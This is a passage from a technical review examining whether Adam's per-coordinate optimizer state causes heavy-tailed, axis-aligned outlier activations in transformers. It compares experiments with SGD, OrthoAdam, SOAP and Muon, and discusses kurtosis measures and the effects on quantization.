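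With Adam, the outputs of the rotated twins differed by 0.4% after one step, about ten thousand times the difference between the perturbed twins. After 1,500 steps, the rotated twins' query-key products differed by 56% on average. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated twins continued to match up to small numerical errors. Muon's rotated twins diverged late in training, but its perturbed twins diverged just as much, so numerical instability explains the difference.

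Training with Adam also changed the query-key products in more directions. The average effective rank of the change was 12.3 for SGD, 14.2 for scalar-Adam and 17.1 for Adam, which agrees with the matrix experiments. The higher rank did not clearly reduce accuracy, since the models got about 40% of the held-out sums right with every optimizer.

Adam's rotated twins also performed about equally well. On a text task, one pair ended with validation losses of 1.579 and 1.585. Singh then averaged the weights of such twins, after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. The averaged model's loss was 0.052 higher than the twins', so their weights were not exactly interchangeable. For two models with unrelated starting points, the increase was 1.72. By this measure, the choice of basis inside the heads had a real effect, but only about 3% as large as that of a new random initialization.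 When the twins shared their first 100 training steps before the rotation, the increase in loss from averaging nearly disappeared.

LoRA adapters, which also have this symmetry, gave a similar result. After one step of Adam, the two twins' products differed by 79%, while with SGD, scalar-Adam and Muon they agreed to within rounding error. At the end of fine-tuning on text, the products from Adam differed by 28%, but the twins' held-out losses differed by less than 0.001.

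## The argument from Adam to heavy-tailed, axis-aligned weights and activations

Singh's rotated twins show that the choice of coordinates affects which network Adam finds. They don't show that the network lines up with those coordinates. The argument that it does, and that this explains the few very large coordinates in trained transformers, has four steps:

- The function that a transformer computes does not fix a basis for its residual stream.
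- Adam does fix one, because it keeps a second moment for every stored weight.
- Structure in the network should therefore gather on the axes of that basis.
- It should appear there as a few coordinates with very large values.

The statements about transformers and about Adam are well supported. The two conclusions need a further premise, because an optimizer can depend on the axes and still spread activations unusually evenly across them.

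Researchers accept the argument with varying confidence. Elhage and colleagues (2023) reached it by elimination. After ruling out layer normalization and rounding errors, they knew of no basis-dependent operation stronger than Adam's, but they blamed Adam only provisionally because they couldn't exclude an unidentified mechanism. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, call adaptive optimizers the "primary contributor" to outlier activations and suspect that the outlier coordinates don't represent anything in the input. *S2D* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that the outliers' magnitudes are preventable artifacts of AdamW's preference for a basis. He and colleagues attribute the most extreme outliers to per-coordinate step sizes combined with the normalization that most transformers apply before each layer.

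### What equivariance rules out

A symmetry argument, deduced from the definitions rather than taken from a published result, shows why something in training must depend on the axes. If a transformer's normalization has no learned per-coordinate scale and the initial weights of each matrix are drawn from one Gaussian distribution, rotating the residual stream turns the initial weights into another equally likely set with the same loss. From the rotated start, an equivariant optimizer reaches the rotated version of the same trained network, so every orientation of the trained network is equally likely. A stream vector with a random orientation has an average kurtosis of exactly $3d/(d+2)$, or 2.99 for 768 coordinates.

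A rotation-equivariant optimizer could still produce a direction with very large activations, but that direction would lie along an axis only by a rare coincidence. Adam is not rotation-equivariant, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it, but its lack of equivariance alone doesn't determine whether such a direction will lie along an axis.

Transformers also don't seem to need any particular orientation. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) inserted a fixed rotation partway through a 12-layer language model before training it. Twenty-five runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality, and ordinary models trained from different seeds represented concepts in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. These results support the claim that the function a model computes doesn't determine its basis. They don't show whether concepts align with the stored coordinates, because Oskin measured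 angles to the directions that the output matrix reads.

An outlier coordinate thus needs two things, a direction with large activations and a reason for that direction to lie near an axis. An identity from He and colleagues separates the two. Let $X$ hold the stream vectors of $n$ inputs, one per row, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2 ,$$

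where Kurt is their version of kurtosis, computed from the typical size of each coordinate. The right side measures how similar the inputs' vectors are, and rotating the stream doesn't change it. Rotation only shifts the total on the left between kurtosis and correlations among coordinates. If every input gave the same vector, the right side would be $n^2d^2$. Depending on the orientation, the kurtosis could then be anything from its minimum of 1 to its maximum of $d$.

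He et al. found that kurtosis rose and fell with input similarity in models trained with Adam. With SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated basis, the inputs were even more similar but kurtosis was lower, because the similarity appeared as correlations between coordinates. Large shared directions can therefore arise without a preference for the standard basis, though that preference affects whether they align with the axes.

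### Four meanings of "heavy-tailed"

Papers on optimizers use the term "heavy-tailed" for at least four quantities, and rotating the residual stream changes only two of them.

| Quantity | What a heavy tail means | Changes under rotation? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight entries | a few stored weights are very large | yes |
| Singular values of weight matrices | a few directions have much larger gains than the rest | no |
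| Activations across coordinates | a few stream coordinates are very large | yes |
| Length of the gradient noise | a few batches have gradients far from the average | no |

The argument about Adam concerns activations across coordinates, and weight entries only insofar as they produce those activations. It is not directly connected to gradient noise. *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* measured the length of that noise, and Kunstner and colleagues later ruled out the noise as the main reason for Adam's speed.

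Gradients can also have a heavy tail across parameters, even when every batch contains the full data set, according to *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023). This tail does depend on the axes, but it is no reason to think Adam causes heavy-tailed weights, because gradient descent passes the tail on to the weights, while Adam's per-coordinate division removes much of it.

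A matrix can have heavy-tailed entries without having heavy-tailed singular values, or the reverse. In the 768-by-768 identity matrix, all singular values are equal, but the entries have a kurtosis of 768. In a matrix of ones, the entries have a kurtosis of 1, but only one singular value is nonzero. *S2D* overlooks this difference when it uses findings about activation kurtosis to explain large singular values. Rotating a matrix on either side leaves its singular values unchanged, so a preference for one basis can't directly explain why some are large.

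### Adam and heavy-tailed singular values

Adam seems to produce heavier-tailed singular values than gradient descent, at least in small networks. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) reports one large outlier after training with SGD and a heavy tail after training with Adam. A few large Adam steps followed by small SGD steps also produced a heavy tail, so Adam did not have to run throughout training.

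In *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, Liu (2026) studied how long the tail takes to form. Liu trained two-layer networks on synthetic data with full batches and checked the weight matrix at intervals. Adam's first step could create a single spike in the spectrum, which later spread into a heavy tail if the learning rate was large enough. Larger spikes spread sooner, and wider networks took longer. Neither gradient descent nor sign descent produced a heavy tail at any setting Liu tried, although Liu cites earlier work in which large gradient-descent steps did. Sign descent lacks Adam's running averages, so the tail in these networks probably depends on them.

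Liu also proves that Adam does not always spread the spike. If every gradient is a multiple of the same matrix $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are fixed vectors, each of Adam's updates also has a single nonzero singular value (ignoring $\epsilon$). Whether Adam produces a heavy tail therefore depends on the problem's gradients.

A companion report, *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (Liu, 2026), derives the tail for Adam in an idealized Gaussian model. The derivation assumes that a power law already describes part of the spectrum after the first spike, so it explains how Adam passes on a power law but not where the power law comes from. It also requires a hidden layer much narrower than the input, but the hidden layers in Liu's experiments were 1.5 times as wide as the input.

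### Corners and axes

The same matrix $uv^\top$ shows why axis-dependence need not produce large coordinates. Consider a matrix that writes to the residual stream. For a single token, its gradient is $uv^\top$, where $u$ is the gradient with respect to the stream and $v$ is the layer's hidden activation vector. If no entry is zero, sign descent changes the matrix by

$$-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(u)\,\mathrm{sign}(v)^\top .$$

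Every entry of this step has size $\eta$, so its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. When the same token comes up again, the layer's output has changed by $-\eta\lVert v\rVert_1\,\mathrm{sign}(u)$, which moves every stream coordinate equally far. Gradient descent would have moved the output along $u$, with a kurtosis of about 3 if $u$ points in a random direction. Sign descent privileges the standard basis, but it favours the corners of the cube over the axes and lowers kurtosis.

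Adding up many sign steps does not by itself produce heavy tails. If a weight's steps are independent coin flips, the kurtosis after $T$ steps is $3 - 2/T$. If every weight moves steadily in one direction, the kurtosis stays at 1.

AdamW's limit of $\pm1/\lambda$ on the weights leaves plenty of room for outliers in practice. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is 10, while a weight whose gradient is pure noise typically stays within about 0.07 of zero. If most weights did reach the limit, their tails would be light, with a kurtosis close to 1.

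A toy model shows what a heavy tail would require. Suppose two stream coordinates start at 1 and 1.1, and each grows at a rate equal to its own size raised to a power $p$. Compare them when the smaller one reaches 10:

- With $p = 1$, the larger is at 11, and its lead is still 10%.
- With $p = 0$, as in sign descent, the larger is at 10.1, and the lead has almost disappeared.
- With $p = 2$, the larger is at 110.

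Only $p = 1$ gives the same growth in every rotated basis, for the same reason that an equivariant entrywise update has to be linear. Losing equivariance rules out $p = 1$ but allows both $p < 1$ and $p > 1$, so it permits heavy tails without implying them.

Even equal-sized weights can produce an outlier if their signs match those of the activations. Suppose a matrix maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 stream coordinates, every weight is $\eta$ or $-\eta$, and every hidden activation is 1 or −1. A row whose signs are unrelated to the activations typically gives an output of magnitude about $55\eta$, while a row whose signs all match gives $3{,}072\eta$. One matching row raises the kurtosis of the output to about 490, although the kurtosis of the weights is still 1. If all 768 rows matched, the kurtosis of the output would be 1.

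So some coordinates must differ from the rest, but Adam applies the same rule to all of them. Because Adam is equivariant under signed permutations, reordering the stream's coordinates at the start of training would reorder any outliers in the same way. The difference has to begin in the initial weights and grow during training. Three mechanisms could make it grow.

### Steady gradient signs

Under Adam, a parameter whose gradient never changes moves $\eta T$ in $T$ steps, while one whose gradient is pure noise follows a random walk and ends about $\eta\sqrt T$ from its start. After 10,000 steps the distances are $10{,}000\eta$ and $100\eta$, a ratio of 100 to 1. With weight decay, the ratio is still about 96 to 1 at $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$.

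Most gradients mix signal and noise. If the average gradient is a fraction $r$ of the noise, steady movement overtakes random wandering after about $1/r^2$ steps, or 100 steps for $r = 0.1$ and 10,000 for $r = 0.01$. Weights that look noisy early in training can therefore still travel far in a long run.

These distances could give the weights a very heavy tail. If one weight in 1,000 moved steadily and the rest wandered, the kurtosis of the weights after 10,000 steps would be about 830. But if the steady weights were scattered at random, each row of 3,072 weights would contain about three of them, and the stream activations would have a kurtosis of only about 3.3. (These figures, like the toy model, are illustrative calculations, not measurements.) To produce an outlier coordinate, the steady weights must be concentrated in the same row, with signs that match a common pattern of activations.

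Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, so a tiny but consistent gradient can move a weight as far as a large gradient can. Steady gradients also add up under SGD, so the ratio of 100 to 1 alone does not distinguish the two optimizers.

The closest published evidence concerns the path of all the parameters together. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) describes a slow, consistent drift along this path and attributes it to momentum and the second moment. With $\beta_2 = 0$, the share of the movement along the main direction fell from about 68% to 52%. But this setting makes Adam divide by the size of the current gradient, which can be close to zero. The drift became about 2,000 times as large and the model failed at its task, so the comparison is weak evidence about normal training.

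If steady gradient signs cause outliers, the largest weights should have grown roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and their ratio $|\hat m|/\sqrt{\hat v}$ should have stayed unusually high. Signum should also produce outliers, because it moves every weight with a steady gradient sign by the full learning rate at each step, without using a second moment.

### Large steps for a few parameters

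Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their models act on the outlier coordinates. For example, many are in the rows of output matrices that write to those coordinates. They infer that Adam must have given these weights larger updates than the others. This doesn't necessarily follow, because updates of ordinary size would also produce large weights if their signs were more consistent.

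Adam's longest steps, which follow a long run of tiny gradients, are one possible source of such updates. But He and colleagues still saw outliers in runs with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and no momentum, where no step can exceed about 4.5 times the learning rate, so outliers don't seem to require very large steps.

They also measured how each training step changes kurtosis. If an activation $x$ changes by a small amount $\Delta$, its fourth power becomes

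$$(x+\Delta)^4 = x^4 + 4x^3\Delta + 6x^2\Delta^2 + \dots$$

The quadratic term is never negative, unlike the linear term, which can have either sign. In a transformer with 130 million parameters trained by Adam without momentum, the quadratic term drove most of the growth in the average fourth power. A smaller learning rate, a larger $\epsilon$ and SOAP all reduced this term.

With momentum, the linear term dominated instead. Part of this switch may come from how the growth is divided between the terms. Momentum spreads each gradient's effect over many steps, and splitting a change of 1 into ten changes of 0.1 reduces the sum of their squares from 1 to 0.1. The rest of the growth then counts as linear.

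A positive quadratic term doesn't guarantee a heavier tail, because it also raises the average square, which appears in the denominator of kurtosis. If every entry of an activation vector changes by the same small amount with a random sign, kurtosis rises on average when it is below 3 and falls when it is above 3. Random changes can produce a heavy tail only if they are larger in coordinates that are already large.

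On this account, the largest weights should have unusually small second moments, and raising $\epsilon$ should shrink the outliers. He and colleagues found that raising $\epsilon$ does shrink them, but this also fits the steady-sign account, because a large $\epsilon$ slows weights with small, steady gradients. Training with signum would be a better test because it gives every parameter the same step size. If outliers depend on larger steps for a few parameters, signum should not produce them.

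### Layers that share a basis

All layers of a transformer read and write the same residual stream coordinates. Suppose an early layer writes a little more strongly to coordinate 7. Later layers receive a stronger signal through the weights that read that coordinate, and training may make them depend on it more. If so, training then pushes earlier layers to write to it even more strongly. If this feedback makes large coordinates grow faster than in proportion to their size, it corresponds to $p > 1$ in the toy model.

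The feedback does not depend on Adam, since layers can also reinforce a shared direction under gradient descent, but there nothing aligns that direction with a coordinate axis. Adam could align it by moving the weights for each coordinate separately. Adam could also weaken the feedback, as it did in the hidden-matrix problem, where its larger relative steps let small directions catch up. It is not known which effect is stronger in a transformer.

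Elhage and colleagues suggested that layers "collude" in this way, because little of the heavy tail remained when they gave each layer its own random basis. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) found bands of large entries in the attention matrices of LLaMA-3, and the same stream coordinates recurred across layers. This is expected if layers reinforce each other's use of particular coordinates, but a network could also reuse a coordinate because it carries something useful. The study did not compare optimizers.

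If reinforcement is the cause, the layers of a model should mostly have outliers in the same coordinates, and those coordinates should differ between random seeds. Outliers should also be stronger in deeper networks, where more layers can reinforce the same coordinate. Steady signs could be part of the same process, since a coordinate that many layers use in the same way would tend to receive consistent gradients.

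## Experiments that change the optimizer or its basis and measure outliers

Six groups have trained transformers with an optimizer other than Adam, or with Adam in a different basis, and measured how large the outliers became. Most of them changed other things at the same time, which makes the effect of the basis harder to isolate. They also did not all compute kurtosis the same way.

### Kurtosis by token and by coordinate

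Kaul and colleagues average the kurtosis of each token's vector, as Elhage and colleagues do, while He and colleagues use the typical size of each coordinate. One could also pool the entries of all tokens into a single distribution. The formula in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) fits either the per-token or the pooled method, and the paper reports excess kurtosis.

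The table shows the three methods applied to invented activations for 1,000 tokens and 1,000 coordinates. All values are drawn from a standard Gaussian except for the entries described.

| Activations | Averaged over tokens | From coordinate sizes | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| One coordinate is 20 for every token | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| A different coordinate is 20 for each token | 83 | 1 | 83 |
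| One coordinate is 1,000 for a single token | 4 | 251 | 250,000 |

All three methods detect an outlier dimension in the usual sense, a coordinate that is large for every token. Their results differ in the last two rows. When each token has its large entry in a different coordinate, the coordinate sizes don't reveal those entries. A single extreme token barely affects the per-token average but dominates the pooled figure.

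The first two methods can't give a value above the number of coordinates. He and colleagues report increases of more than four orders of magnitude at a width of 768, where their measure can only range from 1 to 768. They may have plotted the measure minus its minimum.

### Rotations between the layers and the stream

Elhage and colleagues followed up on Tim Dettmers's observation that a few residual stream coordinates in large transformers can reach 20 times the size of any other. They studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates, and counted any activation above 6 in absolute value as an outlier. Over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 coordinates. Kurtosis was far above 3, but randomly rotating the recorded vectors brought it down to almost exactly 3.

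They then replaced LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred basis, because it does not subtract the mean and has one learned scale for the whole vector. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its tails were at least as heavy. Outliers can therefore form without learned per-coordinate scales in the normalization layers.

Elhage and colleagues next tested whether rounding errors were the cause, since floating-point numbers lose precision when large and small values are added. Rotating the trained model's residual stream changed its loss of about 3.02 by less than changing the random seed would. To look for effects during training, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from the stream or writes to it.

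In one model, all layers shared a rotation $Q$. If a layer writes $QW_{\text{out}}h$ to the stream, a later layer reads

$$W_{\text{in}}Q^\top QW_{\text{out}}h = W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}h ,$$

so the rotation cancels. With basis-free normalization and exact arithmetic, this model would follow the same training path as an unrotated one. Only the addition of the layers' outputs takes place in a different basis. The vectors in the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but once a layer had rotated them back, their tails were about as heavy as in the original model. If rounding during these additions caused the outliers, they should have lined up with the stream's new axes. They lined up instead with the storage basis of the weights, where Adam also keeps its second moments.

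In the other model, every read and every write had its own rotation. These rotations don't cancel, so a value that one layer writes to its coordinate 7 reaches the next layer spread over all 1,280 coordinates. The stream's kurtosis was again about 3. In the layers' own bases, only small tails remained, mostly in the early layers.

Adam still treated every stored weight separately in this model, so its dependence on the axes was not enough to produce large outliers when the layers had no basis in common. This is what one would expect if layers reinforce each other's use of a coordinate. But Elhage and colleagues never changed the optimizer, so these experiments suggest that the storage basis is special without showing that Adam makes it so.

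### Why the loss stayed the same

Both rotated models reached the same loss as the original, apart from slight differences early in training. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that rotating GPT-2's whole parameter space slowed Adam by 16%. The model with the shared rotation should match the original, because that rotation leaves Adam's path unchanged. The independent rotations do change the path, but they mix far fewer kinds of weights than a global rotation, which may explain why they had so little effect on the loss.

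Suppose a layer reads the stream through $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$. Running Adam on the stored matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ is the same as running it on the combined matrix in coordinates that rotate each row separately. Each row holds the weights into one hidden unit. Where a layer writes to the stream, the rotation acts on the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$, each of which holds the weights out of one hidden unit. The rotation therefore mixes up to 1,280 weights at a time, all attached to the same hidden unit. In the embedding matrix, it mixes only numbers that describe the same token.

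A global rotation also mixes weights from different tokens, hidden units and layers. Adam keeps separate step sizes for common and rare tokens when the residual stream is rotated, but not under a global rotation. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, rotating within each token's row likewise did no noticeable harm.

Zhang and colleagues' input-wise rotation, which mixes the weights in each column, trained worse than their rotation within rows. A stream rotation also acts on columns in the matrices that write to the stream, yet Elhage and colleagues found equal loss with one. Zhang and colleagues, however, rotated the columns of every matrix, including those that read the stream. In those matrices, a column connects one stream coordinate to all the hidden units, so rotating it mixes different hidden units. A stream rotation never does this, which could explain why the input-wise rotation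 trained worse. Elhage and colleagues may also have missed a small slowdown, since they compared loss curves and did not measure training speed.

### Replacing Adam with SGD

Caples and Neuhaus compared Adam with SGD by training a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories simple enough for very small models to learn from. With Adam, the excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100 in a run that took less than 15 minutes on one H100 GPU. They then trained the same model using SGD with momentum until it reached the same loss, which took about 16 times as many steps. Its excess kurtosis stayed near zero throughout.

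They conclude that Adam causes the outliers. The two models had the same loss, so we can't attribute the difference to the SGD model having learned less. But replacing Adam with SGD changes more than the dependence on a basis. SGD doesn't divide by past gradients, so the relative step sizes, the length of training and how fast the model learns rare words also change. Any of these could affect whether large activations form.

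Symmetry also limits what we can infer from the SGD model's kurtosis. An equivariant optimizer leaves the stream in a random orientation, so the stream's excess kurtosis should be about zero even if activations along one direction are enormous. The experiment shows that nothing else in this model, such as normalization or rounding, strongly aligned the activations with the axes by itself. It doesn't show whether SGD prevents large activations along any direction or only leaves those directions unaligned with the axes. To find out, one could search the SGD model's stream for directions with unusually large mean squares, which would be detectable in any orientation.

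He and colleagues compared the two optimizers on image classification with a multilayer perceptron, where both converge at similar speeds. SGD again produced smaller outliers, so the difference doesn't depend on SGD's longer training. However, the perceptron's entrywise nonlinearities single out the axes under either optimizer, so it is a poor model of the residual stream.

### OrthoAdam

To isolate the effect of the basis better, one can keep Adam and change only the coordinates in which it computes its moments. Kaul and colleagues do this with OrthoAdam, which draws a fixed random orthogonal matrix for each parameter array and runs Adam on the rotated gradients, as Zhang and colleagues did to study training speed. As written, the algorithm flattens each array into one vector, so the rotation mixes hidden units and tokens as well as residual stream coordinates.

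Kaul and colleagues compared five optimizers by training a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text with each one. Training lasted 40,000 steps, except with SGD, which ran for eight times as long. All five models had a single normalization scale and a modified softmax in the attention layers.

| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
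| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

OrthoAdam nearly matched Adam's perplexity, but its activations had the kurtosis of a Gaussian. OrthoAdam divides by second moments just as Adam does, so in this setting the division produced outliers on the axes only when done in the standard basis. This is much better evidence that the basis matters than the comparison with SGD is.

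Kaul and colleagues attribute the outliers to the running averages of both moments. Their results suggest that the second moment matters more, because SGD with momentum also averages its gradients and had almost no outliers, while RMSProp had large ones without momentum. Still, a kurtosis of 5.0 is higher than one would expect from a random orientation, so something other than the optimizer may also have favoured the axes slightly.

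The largest activation can fall even if the large direction remains. A GPT-2 of this size has 768 residual stream coordinates. If an activation of 432 were spread randomly across them, a typical entry would be about 16 and the largest about 50, which is close to OrthoAdam's 43.5. OrthoAdam may therefore have turned much the same direction away from the axes, though this rough calculation can't distinguish that from a real reduction.

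### The modified softmax

Standard softmax makes the attention weights of a head add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its attention somewhere. It often chooses the first token, which also tends to have the most extreme activations. Kaul and colleagues add 1 to the denominator,

$$\frac{e^{x_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{x_j}} ,$$

which lets a head give little attention to every token. In longer runs, they tested the softmax and OrthoAdam separately and together. The table gives the kurtosis for two models with 130 million parameters, one with the GPT-2 architecture and one with that of Llama 2.

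| Change | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Modified softmax | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, OrthoAdam alone removed most of the excess at ordinary tokens but had little effect on the first token. In the Llama 2 model, it had almost no effect on either unless Kaul and colleagues also changed the softmax. These results show a strong interaction between the attention to the first token and the outliers, although Kaul and colleagues describe them as unrelated problems that need separate solutions. With the standard softmax, Adam's basis can't be the only thing that puts outliers on the axes.

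These results are also difficult to reconcile with the symmetry argument. If OrthoAdam's rotations favour no orientation of the stream, and normalization has a single scale, the trained network should have a random orientation regardless of the softmax. A huge activation at the first token should then point in a random direction and have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured kurtosis was 436, so something in the training still depends on the axes. The cause could be rounding or an implementation that rotates some parameters only partly, but Kaul and colleagues do not identify it.

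The effect of per-coordinate normalization scales is easier to explain, because they single out the axes directly. In the 40,000-step runs with the modified softmax, restoring these scales raised OrthoAdam's kurtosis from 3.0 to 380.9 with RMSNorm and to 188.4 with LayerNorm. Together with the results of Elhage and colleagues, this suggests that Adam's moments and the normalization scales can each produce outliers on the axes without the other.

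For their larger models, Kaul and colleagues report only runs with both changes or neither. At 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together reduced kurtosis from 1,656.5 to 3.1 at the first token and from 351.9 to 3.0 at the others, while perplexity hardly changed. Without a run that used OrthoAdam alone, its share of the reduction can't be determined.

### Learning rate, ε and learned rotations

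He et al. searched for Adam settings that reduce outliers and also tested optimizers that compute their own basis. In transformers with about 130 million parameters, lowering Adam's peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced kurtosis without slowing convergence. This result provides little evidence about the effect of the basis, since the learning rate affects every optimizer.

To study the effect of the basis, they compared AdamW with SOAP, which runs Adam in the basis of Shampoo's eigenvectors, and Adafactor with a version that runs in the same basis. Both rotated optimizers produced much smaller outliers than their unrotated counterparts, even though all the models had the normalization that He and colleagues found to encourage outliers. The pattern held at other batch sizes and learning-rate schedules. Unlike OrthoAdam's random rotations, these rotations come from past gradients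 and speed up training, so slower learning doesn't explain the smaller outliers.

They also trained 125-million-parameter models with three architectures on 12 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia text. The first normalizes the stream before each layer in the usual way. The second adds gates that let attention heads contribute nothing. The third, their own "Outlier Protected" block, has no normalization layers in the stream. It scales down each layer's output and normalizes queries and keys to keep training stable. The table shows kurtosis by their measure, averaged over layers. The first two rows use AdamW.

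| Optimizer | Standard | Gated attention | Outlier Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | 61.4 | 28.8 | 12.0 |
| $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ | 43.6 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| SOAP, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | 5.1 | 16.7 | 1.2 |

Raising $\epsilon$ reduced kurtosis in all three architectures. SOAP reduced it much further in two of them, but did no better than the larger $\epsilon$ in the one with gated attention. Perplexity improved in every case. In the standard architecture, for instance, it fell from 15.40 with the smaller $\epsilon$ to 14.80 with SOAP.

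By this measure, a randomly oriented stream has an expected kurtosis between 1 and 3, depending on how similar the inputs are. The 1.2 for SOAP without normalization is within that range, but 5.1 and 16.7 are above it. The standard and gated models both have LayerNorm with a learned scale for each coordinate, which may explain why changing the optimizer did not completely remove their outliers.

Changing only the architecture can greatly reduce outliers. He et al. used AdamW to train two 7-billion-parameter models on 6 billion tokens, and the models reached similar losses. Kurtosis averaged over layers exceeded 600 in the standard model but peaked below 10 in the Outlier Protected model. An optimizer that depends on the axes therefore does not necessarily produce extreme outliers. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$ also kept the standard model's peak below 10, but it slowed convergence considerably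 at this size.

### Muon in a model of 1.4 billion parameters

Park and colleagues wanted to prevent outliers in a model trained on as much text as a commercial one. They started from a Llama-style transformer with 1.4 billion parameters and made three changes:

- They used Muon for the matrices inside the network and kept Adam for the embeddings, partly because Muon is slow on such large matrices.
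- They replaced the per-coordinate scales of RMSNorm with a single learned scale.
- They inserted a learned square matrix after the embeddings and another before the output matrix. After training, one can multiply these into their neighbours, so they add nothing to the finished model.

They tested the changes in runs of 100 billion tokens.

| Inner matrices | Embeddings | Normalization scales | Extra matrices | Excess kurtosis |
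|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | per coordinate | no | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | per coordinate | no | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Muon | per coordinate | no | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | per coordinate | yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | single | no | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | single | yes | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam with Muon inside the network reduced excess kurtosis by only 13%. Using Muon for the embeddings as well brought the reduction to 80%, but excess kurtosis remained above 300. The optimizer therefore had a large effect, mostly through the embeddings. With Muon inside the network and Adam on the embeddings, the single scale reduced kurtosis by a factor of 24.

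The pattern can be explained by which parts of each model still depend on the axes of the stream. Muon is equivariant to rotations on both sides of a matrix, but the model trained entirely with Muon still has per-coordinate scales, and the model with a single scale still has embeddings that Adam trains in the stream's own basis. The extra matrices separate those embeddings from the stream. They start out orthogonal, so if their orientation is random, Adam's axes no longer correspond to the stream's. Only the last model in the table has neither source of dependence, and its excess kurtosis is close to the zero that symmetry predicts. This explanation is an inference from Muon's equivariance. Park and colleagues describe the extra matrices more simply, as a way to spread outliers over many dimensions.

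Two combinations missing from the table would have tested this explanation further. One is Muon on every matrix with a single scale, which should avoid outliers without the extra matrices if this explanation is right. The other is Adam with a single scale and the extra matrices. Without that run, we can't tell from the table whether Muon is necessary. Outliers would probably remain with Adam, since it produced a kurtosis of 140 with a single scale in the experiments of Kaul and colleagues, though their model was much smaller and had no extra matrices.

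The first figure, 1,818, is hard to interpret because it is unclear how Park and colleagues average over tokens. If it is a per-token average, one of the stream's roughly 2,000 coordinates must account for nearly all of a typical vector's squared length. If it was computed from entries pooled across tokens, a few extreme tokens could produce it.

They then trained a model with all three changes on a trillion tokens. Its kurtosis stayed low throughout, and training ran only about 2% slower than with Adam. The kurtosis values compared in their abstract, 1,818.56 and 0.04, come from the shorter runs.

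### Quantization as evidence

Most of these researchers care about outliers because of quantization, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and computation. The simplest methods divide the range up to the largest entry into equal steps. With 8 bits, an activation of 100 makes each step about 0.79, so a value of 0.3 rounds to zero. A model without outliers should therefore lose less accuracy when quantized.

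With Kaul and colleagues' combined changes, quantization raised GPT-2's perplexity much less. Their coarsest 8-bit method raised the perplexity of the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model from 13.44 to 45.05, but that of the changed model only from 13.33 to 13.45. When they stored only the weights in 4 bits, the ordinary model's perplexity rose to 3,577.7 and the changed model's to 13.6. The Llama 2 model trained with Adam and the standard softmax had high activation kurtosis, yet its perplexity rose only from 17.4 to 21.5 in the 4-bit test. Large activations don't directly affect that test because it quantizes only the weights.

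Park and colleagues compared their trillion-token model with one trained by Adam on the same amount of text. With 4-bit weights and activations, their model averaged 35.7 over ten benchmarks and the Adam model averaged 26.5, scoring close to chance on the multiple-choice tests. They also quantized both models after applying QuaRot, which rotates a trained model's activations. This lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14,475.51 to 16.62 for the Adam model and from 45.92 to 14.38 for theirs. Much of the damage that quantization did to the Adam model therefore came from the orientation of its activations, which one can change after training without changing the model's function.

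Even so, quantization error is an unreliable measure of outliers. In the standard architecture of He and colleagues, raising $\epsilon$ reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6 but increased 8-bit perplexity from 59.0 to 216.2. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) found a larger discrepancy between outliers and quantization error in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters trained with different optimizers. They compared models that had reached the same loss, after storing both weights and activations in 4 bits. At the largest size, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 63.9% for Shampoo, 62.5% for AdamW and 47.8% for Muon.

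Of the six optimizers Vlassis and colleagues tried, Muon produced models with the smallest outliers, measured by the ratio of the largest activation to the median one, and Shampoo produced models with the largest. Neither this ratio nor kurtosis predicted accuracy after quantization. Vlassis and colleagues explain that both measures describe the error at a single layer but not how errors grow as they pass through the rest of the network, so a model with small outliers can still amplify rounding errors badly.

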